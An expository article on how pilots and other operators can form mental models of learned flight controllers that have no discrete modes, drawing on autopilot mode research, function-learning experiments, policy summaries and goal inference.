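# How operators form mental models of learned controllers that lack discrete modes

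## Mental models, modes and learned controllers

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which the person uses to explain and predict what the system does. Pilots hold mental models of their autopilots, and a good part of cockpit training and display design exists to make those models accurate enough to fly by. Conventional autopilots lend themselves to this, because engineers wrote their rules by hand and sorted them into named states, called modes, which a pilot can learn one at a time. Some newer controllers come out of training or numerical optimization instead, and they have no list of modes to learn. How the people who operate them can still come to anticipate them is an open question, to which researchers have given roughly five answers. (A controller, in the engineer's sense, is the machine or program that issues commands. The person who directs aircraft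 by radio is an air traffic controller.)

### What a mental model is for

Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, found that few researchers who used the phrase "mental model" defined it, and that some used it so broadly that it meant no more than "knowledge". They objected that research using this broad sense could only conclude that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They defined a mental model as whatever enables a person to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it operates and what it is doing now, and predict its later state. For example, a pilot might describe an autopilot as holding the aircraft at a chosen altitude, explain that the nose has just dropped because that altitude is near, and predict that the aircraft will be level within a minute. The definition does not specify whether the pilot works out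 these answers or remembers them.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, adds that a good mental model also includes the system's limits, beyond which it stops working as it should. Practical pilot training covers much the same points. The *Autopilot Tutor Workbook* (1999), a training course on one type of autopilot, aims to prepare pilots to answer questions such as "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The second question is usually more pressing for someone supervising a machine, because they need to step in before it acts.

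### How modes let a pilot predict an autopilot

According to a pilot handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an autopilot takes over tasks such as holding an altitude, climbing to an assigned one or turning to a heading. Each task typically has its own mode. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define a mode as "the system's manner of behavior". A component can be in only one of its modes at a time, and an aircraft has several automated components, so its status at any moment is a list of its active modes. Taken literally, that definition would give almost any controller modes, because every controller behaves in some manner. The narrower sense that matters in the cockpit is a named state, shown to the operator, in which the automation follows one fixed set of rules.

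Garmin's manuals give a simple example. When the pilot presses a key during a climb, the system holds the current rate of climb, to the nearest 100 feet per minute, and displays a green "VS", according to Garmin's *Vertical Speed Mode*. Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* explains that if the pilot has set a target altitude, the same key press also arms the mode that will end the climb, and a white "ALTS" shows that this mode is waiting. Once the capture mode is active and the aircraft is within 50 feet of the target, the system automatically switches to holding the altitude and displays a green "ALT", according to Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026). A pilot who knows these rules and reads the labels can predict how the climb will end without knowing anything about the software.

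The rule for entering a mode can be harder to remember than the rule that applies within it. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) mapped the vertical modes of one airliner's autopilot through extensive simulator flights. Its capture mode begins when the altitude still to go equals v²/(2a), where v is the rate of climb and a is the acceleration the autopilot will use to level off. The same formula gives a car's braking distance. The *Autopilot Tutor Workbook* mentions a capture at 0.03 g. At that value, the level-off would start about 175 feet below the target in a climb at 1,100 feet per minute, and about 1,130 feet below it in a climb at 2,800. A pilot who had learned that the autopilot starts to level off about 200 feet below the target would be roughly right in the slower climb but wrong by more than 900 feet in the faster one.

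Few pilots do that calculation in flight, and for most purposes they don't need to. Degani and colleagues call a pilot's model of the machine adequate for a task if the pilot can carry out the task by reasoning from the model, without meeting an ambiguity that matters to the task. Such a model can leave out a great deal. If the pilot only needs to know whether the aircraft will stop at the assigned altitude, the model can omit the exact point where it begins to level off. But the model must not combine two situations if the aircraft will behave differently in them and the task requires the pilot to tell those behaviors apart. Failures of this kind can contribute to mode confusion, in which the operator believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another.

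### Controllers that come out of training

A controller's policy is the rule that turns its sensor measurements into commands. Engineers write the policy of a conventional autopilot. For a learned controller, they specify what counts as good performance, and a computer uses training or numerical optimization to search for a policy that achieves it. The policy is often a neural network, a long formula that computes commands from measurements through layers of simple arithmetic. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, sometimes millions, and training adjusts them until the commands are good. No single number stands for anything a pilot would recognize, such as "begin leveling off".

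Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that matters most for what follows. It needs four notions. The state, s, is the situation as the controller receives it, for instance altitude, speed and rate of climb. The action, a, is what it commands. The reward, r, is a number that scores each step, and the engineers decide how: they might subtract points for distance from the target altitude and more points for a jolt to the passengers. The fourth is the expected value Q(s, a), the total reward the controller can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

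Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the controller has only a few possible actions, it can compare their Q values and take the action with the highest. If the action is a quantity, such as a rate of climb, there are too many candidates to compare one by one. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common remedy, in which an "actor" network issues the command and a "critic" network estimates how much reward will follow.

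From 1999 to 2009, NASA and Boeing ran a program that flew neural networks in the controls of a modified F-15B fighter. Emami and colleagues report that in the program's later phase, when the networks kept adjusting during flight, pitch performance improved in tests of structural damage. Tests of control surface faults gave mixed results, including occasional roll oscillations set off by the pilot's own corrections. A network that changes during flight is harder for an operator to form a mental model of than a policy that stays fixed after training, because its behavior can change after the operator has learned it.

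Such a policy lacks modes in the sense that it has no named states and no display shows any, but its behavior can still change abruptly. Suppose a controller picks whichever of "climb" and "level off" has the higher Q value, and the values are 4.1 and 4.0. A slight drop in airspeed may reverse the order, and the command then changes at once, with no label to mark the change. A network that outputs a continuous quantity can also have regions where a small change in input produces a large change in output, so that it seems to switch between unnamed behaviors.

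### An invented example: one climb, two controllers

Suppose an aircraft is e feet below its target altitude and could be flown by either of two invented controllers, both much simpler than anything in service. The mode-based controller commands a climb of 1,500 feet per minute until e = 500. It then announces "capture" and commands 3e feet per minute, so the climb slows in proportion to the distance left. The learned controller commands 1500·tanh(e/800) feet per minute, where tanh rises from 0 in nearly a straight line and then levels off towards 1. This formula stands in for what a trained network might compute.

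| Feet below target (e) | Mode-based controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,500 ft/min, in climb | 1,480 ft/min |
| 500 | 1,500 ft/min, "capture" begins | 832 ft/min |
| 200 | 600 ft/min, in capture | 367 ft/min |

With 2,000 feet to go, a pilot could hardly tell the two controllers apart on the instruments. With 1,000 feet to go, the learned controller already commands only about 1,270 feet per minute. A pilot used to the mode-based controller would start to wonder why, and might take the early easing for a fault. With 500 feet to go, the mode-based controller is still climbing at full rate, while the learned one has cut its climb rate by nearly half.

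To predict the mode-based controller's climb rate, the pilot needs the altitude, the mode label on the display and the rule for that mode, and can then work out the rate with one multiplication. The learned controller has no mode label, and the question "has it begun to level off?" has no exact answer because the controller has been easing off imperceptibly all along. To predict it, the pilot needs a feel for how the climb rate changes, which can be learned. The rate is close to 1,500 feet per minute far from the target altitude, noticeably lower from about a thousand feet below it, and near the end somewhat less than twice the number of feet remaining. "It climbs and then levels off" is an adequate model of both controllers for a pilot who only needs to know that the aircraft will stop at the right altitude.

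The example makes the learned controller look easier to understand than many would be. Its command follows a simple curve that depends on a single quantity, which the pilot can read off the altimeter. A trained policy may respond to a combination of speed, weight, wind and many other variables, so the curve a pilot has learned on calm days may not hold in a gusty approach. But real mode logic is also more complicated than a fixed 500 feet, as the braking-distance rule shows.

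### Measuring a mental model

Researchers can't inspect a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. In a prediction task, they show someone a situation and ask what the controller will do next. For *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), 25 people watched 20 steps of a human player's movements and then predicted the next five actions. A companion study used the same set-up with a scripted computer agent. Neither the human player nor the scripted agent was a learned controller, but the procedure is standard. The *Autopilot Tutor Workbook* applies it to pilots. With the aircraft climbing through 5,600 feet toward 6,000 at about 1,100 feet per minute, the trainee picks one of four distances at which the nose will start down, and then one of four labels that the display will show when it does. Discrete answers like these are easy to score. With a continuous command,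 the researcher has to decide how close a guess must be, for example whether to accept 900 feet per minute when the true value is 832.

Another way to study mental models is to ask people to describe the system in writing, in an interview or by thinking aloud. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), lay people recruited online watched six videos of a simulated robot learning by reinforcement, three for each of two tasks, and filled in a questionnaire about how they thought it was learning. In one task the robot moved around a small grid, and the other task had continuous actions. Confidence ratings measure how sure people are of an answer, or how well they believe they understand the system as a whole. Behavior is also evidence of people's mental models. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that the moves people make in a game against or alongside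 an AI reveal more about their models than they consciously report.

The fullest version for pilots is the human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real operators respond to the system as it runs. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with events planned to expose particular gaps in their knowledge of the automation. An observer logged their actions against the expected ones. The experimenters also questioned the pilots during quiet stretches of the flight, so that they had to use their knowledge in context rather than just recite it.

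These measures can give different results. Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. The correct procedure includes disconnecting the autothrottle, the system that moves the thrust levers, because at that speed it will otherwise push them forward again. Four of the 20 gave that step at once, but one of the four thought it was merely standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he left it out. A test of action alone would have missed that gap in his understanding. Other pilots knew how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but did not apply that knowledge to the case they were asked about. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. Pilots' confidence was also a poor guide, since they ran into more problems, and more serious ones, than expected from earlier surveys of pilots' own views of their understanding.

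Studies of lay people also show that how well someone describes an algorithm is only loosely related to how well they predict its behavior. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski et al. (2026) compared participants' mental models with what each algorithm was designed to do. Average accuracy rose steadily as the models matched the design more closely, yet many participants predicted well with a model that matched only in part or not at all. The altitude example suggests how this can happen. "It slows down as it gets close" is true of both controllers but too vague to predict a number for either, while someone who wrongly believes that the learned controller has a capture mode starting at 1,000 feet might still predict its commands tolerably well. The choice of test situations matters just as much, because a pilot who had confused the two controllers would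 score perfectly if every test question were set at 2,000 feet to go.

Problems of this sort led Rouse and Morris to a general caution about inferring mental models from performance. A researcher may assume a mental model, calculate how a person who held it would perform, and find that real people perform that way. The assumed model is then useful for predicting performance, but the match does not show that people have that model in their heads. Rouse and Morris complained that researchers in their field drew that conclusion "not infrequently". The same caution applies when a lay participant correctly predicts a game character's next move. The result is evidence about that task, and it applies to a pilot judging a continuous command under time pressure only as far as the two tasks are alike.

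### Five views of how operators can anticipate a learned controller

Some researchers expect operators to learn to anticipate a controller by watching it in enough varied situations, without being taught how it works internally. Others would teach operators the controller's goals so that they can predict the action that best serves those goals. A third approach is to approximate the policy with a short description, such as a decision tree, and have operators learn that. A more modest proposal is to teach operators where the controller is reliable and where it is not, without expecting them to predict most of its individual actions. The remaining view is that designers should adjust the controller until it behaves as pilots already expect. This idea bears directly on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose advisories to pilots come from numerical optimization.

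## The case for learning by experience

Pilots already learn to anticipate the behavior of an airframe, which has no modes and whose equations few of them could write down. An airplane's response to the controls varies continuously with its speed, weight, flap setting and altitude. A pull on the stick that barely lifts the nose at approach speed can pitch it up sharply in a fast cruise. Student pilots learn this by flying with an instructor, rather than from a formula, until they know what to expect from a given pull. After enough hours, they notice at once when the airplane feels sluggish. On the experience view, pilots can learn a trained policy the same way. Its response also varies with the situation, mostly smoothly, so a pilot who has flown with it through enough climbs, turns and approaches should come to anticipate it without knowing anything about the network.

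The comparison with airframes makes learned controllers seem somewhat easier to learn by experience than they are. Airframes all obey the same physics, so much of what a pilot learns on one airplane applies to the next, but two policies trained for the same task can behave quite differently. Pilots also learn an airframe by controlling it, whereas they mostly watch an autopilot. Even an airframe stops responding smoothly in a stall, when the wing loses much of its lift. Flight instructors deliberately show students stalls so that they don't first encounter one by accident.

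### Learning a continuous relation from examples

Psychologists distinguish category learning, in which people learn to label things, as a pilot does with modes, from function learning, in which they learn to predict a quantity, such as a rate of climb. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, had 108 students learn how strongly an unnamed substance aroused people. On each trial, a student saw a bar showing the dose, from 0 to 100, set a second bar to the level of arousal they expected, from 0 to 250, and then saw the correct level. The correct levels followed a straight line for a third of the students, a curve that rises and flattens out for another third, and an arch, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, for the rest. Training lasted 200 trials, with doses between 30 and 70. The students then answered 45 questions without feedback, 15 at new doses inside that range and 30 outside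 it.

Participants were very accurate within the range of doses they had trained on. By the end of training their average error had fallen to 2.4 units out of 250, and at new doses within the range it was only 3.2. The number of different doses they had seen made no reliable difference. Eight doses repeated 25 times each taught them about as much as fifty doses repeated four times each. This is encouraging for the experience view, because it means a pilot need not have met an exact situation if they have met similar ones on either side of it. In a second experiment, the researchers told 24 students only to memorize individual pairs, without mentioning that any relation connected them. After 60 trials, these students had learned the arch-shaped relation anyway.

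Outside the training range, the answers went in roughly the right direction but were too low for the straight line and too high for both curves. The arch falls almost to zero at the ends of the scale. Of the 36 students who learned it in the first experiment, 29 bent their answers downward on both sides, but they still averaged about 63 at the low extreme and 81 at the high one. Five continued the curve on one side only, and two repeated answers they had learned in training. DeLosh and colleagues note that training scores and questions inside the range would not have revealed these differences. Testing pilots on a learned controller only in ordinary conditions would miss such differences too.

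According to *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015), theories of function learning have mostly held either that people estimate an explicit function or that they remember examples and answer by similarity. Neither fits these results well. Someone who only remembered examples could not give answers far beyond them, and someone who had grasped the rule should do as well outside the range of the examples as inside it. DeLosh and colleagues therefore proposed that people remember examples and extend them in a straight line when a question falls outside that range. A straight extension of a curve that bends downward lies above the curve, as the students' answers did.

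The learned controller in the invented climb has a curve of this kind. Suppose a pilot has watched it only within 600 feet of the target. In that range, the command rises from 693 feet per minute at 400 feet to 953 at 600. A straight line through those points reaches about 2,770 feet per minute at 2,000 feet, but the controller would command 1,480.

A real pilot would probably do better than that, because they have seen many autopilots hold a steady climb. But this knowledge can also mislead. In the doctoral dissertation *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, people tended to fall back on prior beliefs when extrapolating, even after they had learned the training relation very well. A pilot who anticipates a learned controller perfectly on ordinary days may go back to expecting the old autopilot's behavior in an unusual situation. Experience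 can change those beliefs too. In three experiments, Li, Callaway and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to learn functions*, found that people adjust which function shapes they expect based on those they have encountered, so a pilot's second learned controller may well be easier to learn than the first.

This evidence comes from tasks in which one quantity depends on only one other, people see the right answer after every guess, and there is no emergency. A trained policy may depend on a dozen quantities at once, and pilots are rarely prompted to predict what an autopilot will do. Practice also does not always improve people's predictions of learned agents. It did not in Anderson and colleagues' study of a game agent.

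### Splitting one relation into several

People also handle a complicated relation by dividing it into parts. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experts to predict the spread of bush fires. The experts were usually accurate, but they made large errors when the two main influences, wind and slope, opposed each other. Fire tends to spread with the wind and uphill, so the outcome is uncertain when a light wind blows downhill. In such cases the experts' predictions depended on how the experimenters described the fire. When it was presented as a back-burn, which crews light in the path of a larger fire to starve it of fuel, the experts expected it to climb the slope. When a physically identical fire was presented as one to be controlled, they expected it to follow the wind downhill.

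The habit is sensible in the field. Crews light back-burns only when the wind is light, so the label normally indicates wind speed quite well and fails only when someone separates the two. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang later produced the effect in non-experts. Their participants learned a U-shaped relation between wind speed and the speed of the fire. One label mostly accompanied the falling half of the curve, and another the rising half. On new questions, participants extended each half much as people who had seen only that half did.

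How generally people do this is less clear. *Population of Linear Experts* (2004) proposes that people partition their knowledge whenever a task is complex, and approximate a curve with a set of straight lines. When researchers fitted that theory and the model of DeLosh and colleagues to individual learners, the straight-line theory generally matched the learners' answers during training better, but the older model better predicted their answers to new inputs. In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, Yang and Lee had people forecast the position of a target moving along a sine curve, and only some participants let the context cue direct their forecasts. Difficulty also seems to matter. In one set of experiments on sorting shapes into categories, partitioning was absent only when people learned the task fast and became very good at it.

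If pilots partition in the same way, they will invent modes for a controller that has none. Suppose a learned controller eases off earlier when the aircraft is heavy, and a pilot's heavy flights all happen to be overnight. The pilot may come to think of the controller as gentle at night and brisk by day. The pilot's predictions will be right until the first heavy flight in daylight. A pilot who is confused about a conventional autopilot's mode can find the mistake by checking the display, but the display can't correct this pilot because it doesn't show the invented modes.

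### Control without description

The experience view also needs people to be able to handle a system that they cannot describe. The classic evidence is a simulated sugar factory. The player sets the size of the workforce, W, and the computer works out the sugar output, P, from the equation

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

where W counts hundreds of workers, P counts thousands of tons, and both stay between 1 and 12. On about two thirds of the turns the computer also moves the output one step up or down at random. The player doesn't see the equation and has to hold output at 9,000 tons. The obvious approach goes wrong. If the last output was 6,000 tons and the player hires 900 workers, output jumps to 12,000; if the player keeps the 900, it drops back to 6,000 and, random steps aside, goes on swinging between the two. Hiring 800 first brings it to 10,000, after which a steady 900 keeps it between 8,000 and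 10,000, close enough to count as on target.

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people significantly better at controlling systems of this sort but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but did not change their control. Instruction improved control only when people also talked aloud as they worked. Dienes and Berry (1997) conclude more generally that people can learn to bring a complex system to a target and keep it there without being able to freely describe how to make the decisions.

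The written questions were largely a prediction task. A typical one gave the current workforce, the current output and the next workforce, and asked for the next output. Practice therefore improved people's ability to steer the system but not their ability to predict it. This supports the experience view less than it first seems to. It suggests that a pilot could master a controller that nobody can explain, but a pilot who supervises a learned controller mainly needs to predict what it will do.

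*Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers an explanation more favorable to learning by experience. In the 1984 work, the better controllers had tended to give worse answers, which some psychologists took as a sign of two separate kinds of learning. Buchner and his co-authors observed that people who control the factory well keep it near the target, so they repeatedly see the same few changes and encounter less variety than people who control it badly. The questions, however, covered all the changes the factory can make. In their first experiment, 38 students played two rounds of 30 turns each. The factory has 144 possible combinations of 12 outputs and 12 workforces, and the students met about 20 different ones per round. They answered about 5 of 12 questions correctly. Across two experiments, the better controllers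 did see fewer different changes, and people who had seen more of them answered more questions correctly, though the pattern held only under certain conditions. The researchers also expected that someone with long enough practice would work out a rule and then do well at both controlling the factory and answering the questions.

On this account, the skilled players had learned well from experience, but their skill had limited the range of situations they experienced. Something similar may happen to pilots. A controller that works well keeps the aircraft close to where it should be, so a pilot can watch it for hundreds of hours without seeing how it responds to large deviations.

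Knowledge that people can't put into words is also hard to pass on. A pilot who has it can't brief a colleague, so every new pilot would have to acquire it in the air or in a simulator. Researchers dispute whether the sugar-factory players' knowledge is of this kind. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) begins with the methodological difficulties of establishing whether knowledge is explicit, then turns to whether players can pass theirs on.

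### Pilots and air-combat agents

A few military pilots have encountered learned controllers in flight or in simulated combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) then put learned agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in 2023 flew it against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. In 2025 the German company Helsing and the aircraft maker Saab flew Helsing's agent, Centaur, on a Gripen E fighter, again with a safety pilot on board.

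These flights are evidence that learned agents can fly combat maneuvers, but they are weak evidence about whether pilots can anticipate those maneuvers. A score of five to nil measures who flew better, and five bouts are very few compared with the 200 trials that students needed to learn a curve with one input. A safety pilot who leaves the controls alone may have foreseen every maneuver, or may only have seen that the aircraft stayed within safe limits. Pilots remarked afterwards that an agent flew smoothly or aggressively, but a pilot can judge an opponent's style accurately without being able to predict which way it will turn next. To measure anticipation, a researcher would have to freeze a recorded engagement, ask the pilot to mark where the agent will be a few seconds later, and compare the mark with the recording.

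### Rare situations and simulators

The main objection to relying on experience is that pilots get the least of it in the situations where they most need to understand the controller. They can easily learn how it behaves in calm cruise, where its behavior seldom matters much, but most will never see in service how it behaves with a damaged tail or in a violent gust, when its behavior may matter a great deal. Conventional automation has the same problem. Many of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied were caught out by an aborted takeoff, which airline pilots rarely have to perform.

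The usual reply is that simulators can supply the missing experience, as they already do for engine failures. The function-learning results support this, since people predict accurately between the examples they have seen and poorly beyond them. A simulator session that adds more extreme examples lets operators interpolate where they would otherwise have to extrapolate. The students did as well with eight doses as with fifty, so instructors might do better to spread a few cases widely than to cluster many in the middle of the range.

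With more inputs, though, there are too many cases to show a pilot. If a policy responds to six quantities and the instructor wants eight values of each, there are 262,144 combinations, which would take more than 4,000 hours at a minute each. A simulator can also present only the situations its designers anticipated. If the controller was trained in the same simulator, situations missing from its training will also be missing from the pilot's. Someone has to choose which situations pilots see, and researchers have tried using an algorithm to do this.

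### Choosing what to show

A policy summary is a small set of clips of a controller at work, chosen to give people an idea of how it behaves in general. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) states this formally: a summary is a set of k trajectories, each of which consists of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them. The number k is small because people cannot review everything. Amir and Amir introduced the best-known method for picking the clips, HIGHLIGHTS, in 2018. It rests on a score for how much is at stake in a state s:

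I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The score is the difference in expected value between the best and worst available actions. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), the algorithm runs the controller in simulation and computes the score at every step. A new state replaces the lowest-scoring state in the summary if it scores higher, and the algorithm saves the neighboring states and actions with it so that viewers see how the situation arose and what followed. A version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replacing that one if the new state scores higher. This allows less important but different situations to stay in the summary.

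In the earlier example, with clear air above, climbing is worth 4.1 and leveling off 4.0, so the score is 0.1. With another aircraft just overhead, climbing is worth −40 and leveling off is still worth 4.0, so the score is 44. HIGHLIGHTS keeps the second situation and drops the first, which is reasonable if the aim is to show pilots what the controller does when a mistake would have serious consequences.

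Using the score is less reasonable if the aim is to help pilots predict the command. The command flips most easily in near-ties like the first situation, so pilots are most likely to guess wrong where the score is lowest. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a variant of the score as its baseline, the gap between the best action and the second best. This variant ranks such near-ties low even when a third action would be disastrous. The paper's own proposal, which builds summaries from states where two agents disagree, is more promising for pilots who are changing systems. A summary comparing a conventional autopilot with its learned replacement would show pilots where their old expectations will fail.

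Other researchers have found the stakes score too narrow for their purposes. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accepts that the score picks out clips that convey what a policy is doing, but notes that high-scoring states are not necessarily ones to aim for. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also looks for other kinds of key moment, because it is concerned with whether people understand an agent's limitations as well as its abilities. For continuous commands, the score also depends on the designer's choices. If the action is a rate of climb, for example, the "worst action" depends on how extreme a rate the designer includes.

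The user studies of these summaries have used games. Amir and Amir showed people clips of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training, and clips chosen by importance helped viewers judge correctly which agents were better. Huber, Weitz and colleagues extended this to neural-network agents in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards: one for the ordinary score, one only for eating the power pills that let Pacman eat the ghosts, and one with a penalty of 100 points for being caught. They recruited 133 people online to watch summaries built around five moments of play. Half saw moments that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had chosen, and the others saw moments drawn at random from the game. Some participants in each half also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that the network was responding to.

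Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy in writing, and chose which of two agents they would rather have play for them. Those who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips named the important objects significantly better than those who saw random clips, and were more satisfied. Without saliency maps, they also chose the better agent significantly more often. Adding the maps made no significant difference, although written descriptions showed a trend toward improvement when the maps accompanied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Most participants did not mention using the maps when they justified their answers, and one called the highlighting neither useful nor relevant.

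Choosing the examples well therefore helped people learn about a policy from very few of them, which is the strongest support so far for curated experience. But the participants were lay people watching a game with nine possible actions, and Huber and colleagues did not ask them to predict any moves. The researchers reported that the summaries conveyed the agents' goals better than anything else.

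## The case for understanding the controller's goals

If viewers of the Ms. Pacman clips learned the agents' goals best, those goals may also be the most useful thing they could have learned. A trained policy pairs far more situations with commands than anyone could watch in a simulator or remember. The objective its engineers set is much shorter, often a few weighted terms. On the goals view, a pilot who knows the objective can work out what the controller will do in a situation they have never seen.

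In a simple enough case, the controller's behavior can be derived exactly from its goals. Suppose an aircraft is e feet below its target altitude, the controller chooses the rate of climb u in feet per minute, and the engineers set a penalty of e² + λu² per minute. The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second penalizes climbing fast. The policy with the lowest total penalty is u = e/√λ. If λ is 0.25, then u = 2e, and the controller commands 1,000 feet per minute with 500 feet to go. If the engineers double λ, it commands only about 707. A pilot who knows the two terms but not their weights can predict that the climb will ease off smoothly, but can't predict the rate of climb.

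Few real objectives yield such a simple formula, and pilots would not do the algebra in flight. Supporters of the goals view expect operators to have a less exact understanding. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, argue that people need only a qualitative understanding of the trade-offs a robot makes. They give the example of a self-driving car that brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety well ahead of efficiency will expect this, but one who doesn't may be frightened.

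### Dennett's three stances

The philosophical basis for this view comes from *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which discusses how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its moves. A player who knows the program can work out the computer's reply by following the instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. Dennett calls this the design stance. People also use it to predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin. From the physical stance, the player would instead predict the move by applying the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. That would work in principle but take far too long, and people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

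Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the computer had, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance, using "intentional" in the philosophical sense, which covers beliefs and desires in general and not only what someone means to do.

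Pilots take the design stance when they read "capture" on the display and apply the rule for that mode. They take the physical stance when they expect trouble because ice has blocked an airspeed probe. A neural network has no parts with functions that a pilot could reason from, so the design stance fails for much the same reason as it did for the chess player, and the pilot has to reason from the controller's goals instead.

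Pilots can reason about the controller's goals without believing that it has a mind. Dennett holds that predicting a computer's behavior takes the same calculation whether we speak of its beliefs and desires or of its stored information and goal specifications. It follows, according to Datteri (2025), that two people who attribute the same mental states to a robot will make the same predictions about it, even if only one of them thinks those states are real.

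According to Dennett, the intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think a system is well designed for its goals and the other stances are impractical. He imagines travelers on a distant planet who find creatures unlike any on Earth. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, the travelers can assume that they mostly do what helps them survive and reproduce, and can predict their behavior on that basis. Training gives operators similar grounds for predicting a learned controller from its objective. The optimizer has discarded the commands that scored badly, so those that remain should serve the objective, at least in situations like those used in training.

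A goal is also worth including in a description only if it adds something that an account of the mechanism leaves out. Saying that a thermostat wants the room at 65 degrees adds little for anyone who knows how the switch works. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs. These behaviors probably have no physiological feature in common that other behaviors lack, but they share a goal, and knowing it makes new predictions possible. By this standard, knowing the goal would help a pilot little with an altitude-hold mode, but it would help more with a learned controller that keeps the ride smooth by slowing down in one situation and changing altitude in another.

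Dennett himself called predictions of this kind "very precarious". The player may be wrong about the computer's goals or about what information it has. There may be no single best move, or the computer may be better at finding it. Pilots would face the same difficulties. A controller that receives no weather-radar data may fly straight toward a storm even if its objective heavily favors a smooth ride. If the objective scores climbing at 4.1 and leveling off at 4.0, knowing it hardly helps a pilot predict which one the controller will choose. The better the controller optimizes, the more often it will choose an action the pilot would not have thought of.

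### Working back from actions to goals

An observer who doesn't know the goal can often infer it from behavior. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. Onlookers might suppose that she has changed her mind about where to go, or has finished an errand they didn't see. Planning runs from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, and Baker and his co-authors propose that people understand actions by running it backwards. They write this as an application of Bayes' rule:

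P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing anything, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. To get the probability of an action, the observer assumes that the agent usually, though not always, does what serves its goal best:

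P(action | situation, goal) ∝ exp(βQ)

Q is the action's expected value if the agent has that goal. β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, so an observer can learn nothing about its goal from its behavior. At a very high β it almost never picks a worse action.

Suppose a pilot is new to a learned controller and thinks it equally likely that the engineers trained it mainly for a smooth ride or mainly for punctuality. There is light turbulence ahead, and the controller slows down. The pilot judges that a smooth-ride controller would do this with probability 0.8 and a punctual one with probability 0.3. (With β = 1 and holding speed as the only alternative, these figures mean that slowing down is worth 1.39 more than holding speed for the first goal and 0.85 less for the second.) The probability that the controller favors a smooth ride is now

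(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73

If it slows down for a second patch of turbulence, and the likelihoods are the same, the probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88. If it then holds its speed through a third patch, the probability falls to 0.67.

The inferred goal is most useful in a new kind of situation. Say that after the second patch the aircraft approaches a storm that would take six extra minutes to avoid. The pilot thinks a smooth-ride controller would take the detour with probability 0.9 and a punctual one with probability 0.2. Weighting these by the pilot's probabilities for the two goals, 0.88 and 0.12, gives a chance of roughly 0.8 that the controller will go around. A pilot who had learned only that the controller slows down in turbulence would have no basis for a prediction. An earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum,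 2005), likewise used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do in new situations or under changed constraints.

The calculation treats the two patches of turbulence as separate evidence, so they have to differ in some way, perhaps in strength or in how late the flight is running. A fixed policy with no random element always gives the same command in the same situation, so the pilot would learn nothing new from a second, identical patch. Even if the controller does nothing at random, the probabilities can describe the observer's uncertainty. Huang and colleagues assume that the robot always behaves optimally but that people can't tell exactly which objective would have produced the path they saw, and one version of this assumption leads to the same formula.

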